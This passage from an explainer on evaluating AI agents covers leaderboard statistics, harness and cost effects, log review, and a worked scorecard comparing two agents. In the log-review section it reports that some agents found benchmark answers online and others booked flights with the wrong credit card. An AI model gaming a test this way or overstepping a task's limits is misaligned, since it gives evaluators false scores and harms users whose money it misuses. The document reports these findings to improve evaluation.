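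A leaderboard needs a further correction because it involves many comparisons at once. Twenty equally good agents form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% level, about ten of them would appear to differ by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only with matched questions and a correction for the number of comparisons. Every agent should also have the same simulated user and grader, because changing either can shift the scores, as in ConDABench.

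### Harness, cost and logs

A difference too large to be chance may still come from something other than the model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service. The project took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

The harness strongly affected scores, as it did in HiL-Dynamics. On the project's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, o4-mini scored 56% in one harness and 18% in another. That gap is far larger than chance would explain, but chance could explain many of the smaller ones. With 50 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 56% is 14 points either way, and the top 13 entries all scored between 44% and 56%. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks.

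Cost is a clearer reason to choose one model over another than these small differences in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on the airline tasks for $180, while o4-mini scored 56% for $11. On ScienceAgentBench, which consists of data analysis and visualisation tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but GPT-5 cost about five times as much. Paying for higher reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

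Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It found that some agents had found the benchmark's answers online and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. It also exposed a fault that would not have been visible from scores alone. The "few-shot" agent in τ-bench's official code receives worked examples along with its instructions, and its file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent $1,000 on runs with this agent, but they excluded the results from their analysis and removed the agent from the leaderboard in December 2025.

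Logs can also explain a sudden improvement. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts how an Anthropic engineer saw a new model do much better at database queries. The transcripts showed that the model had started to limit the number of rows each query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When he fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared. Faults in an evaluation can also lower scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

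### A worked scorecard

Suppose an evaluator gives the manager's original request to two agents, eight times each. Agent A asks what she means. Agent B never asks, but picks a year and states it in its answer. The evaluator grades the analysis as if the fetched data were correct, and grades the final answer on completeness and grounding, so an agent that picks the wrong year is not penalized three times. A run must pass on both the data and the final answer to pass overall.

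| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Data fetched | 7/8 | 4/8 |
| Analysis | 8/8 | 8/8 |
| Tools | 5/8 | 8/8 |
| Question | 8/8 | 0/8 |
| Final answer | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| Average of the five grades | 88% | 70% |
| Runs that pass all five checks | 3/8 | 0/8 |
| Runs that pass both mandatory checks | 6/8 | 4/8 |
| pass@3, mandatory checks | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| pass^3, mandatory checks | 0.36 | 0.07 |
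| First failure in the unsuccessful runs | Data (1), final answer (1) | Question (4) |
| Questions per run | 1.25 | 0 |
| Questions per run when the request is clear | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cost per run | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Cost per successful run | $0.80 | $0.60 |

Agent B's average of 70% overstates its performance, because half of its answers are about the wrong year. Agent B is also cheaper per successful run, but that helps the manager only if she can tell which runs succeeded. Agent A's main faults are that it made three needless web searches, which cost a little money, and that it tends to ask about requests that are already clear, which takes up the manager's time. The evaluator should keep cost and questions in separate rows, because companies will differ on how much they would pay to avoid an interruption.

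The result still depends on how the evaluator treats stated assumptions. If agent B got half credit for its four wrong-year answers, it would score (4 + 4 × 0.5) / 8 = 75%, the same as agent A. Eight runs of one request are also far too few to choose between them. The 95% confidence interval for six successes in eight runs is about 35% to 97%, so the company would need to fill in the same table for a few hundred different requests.
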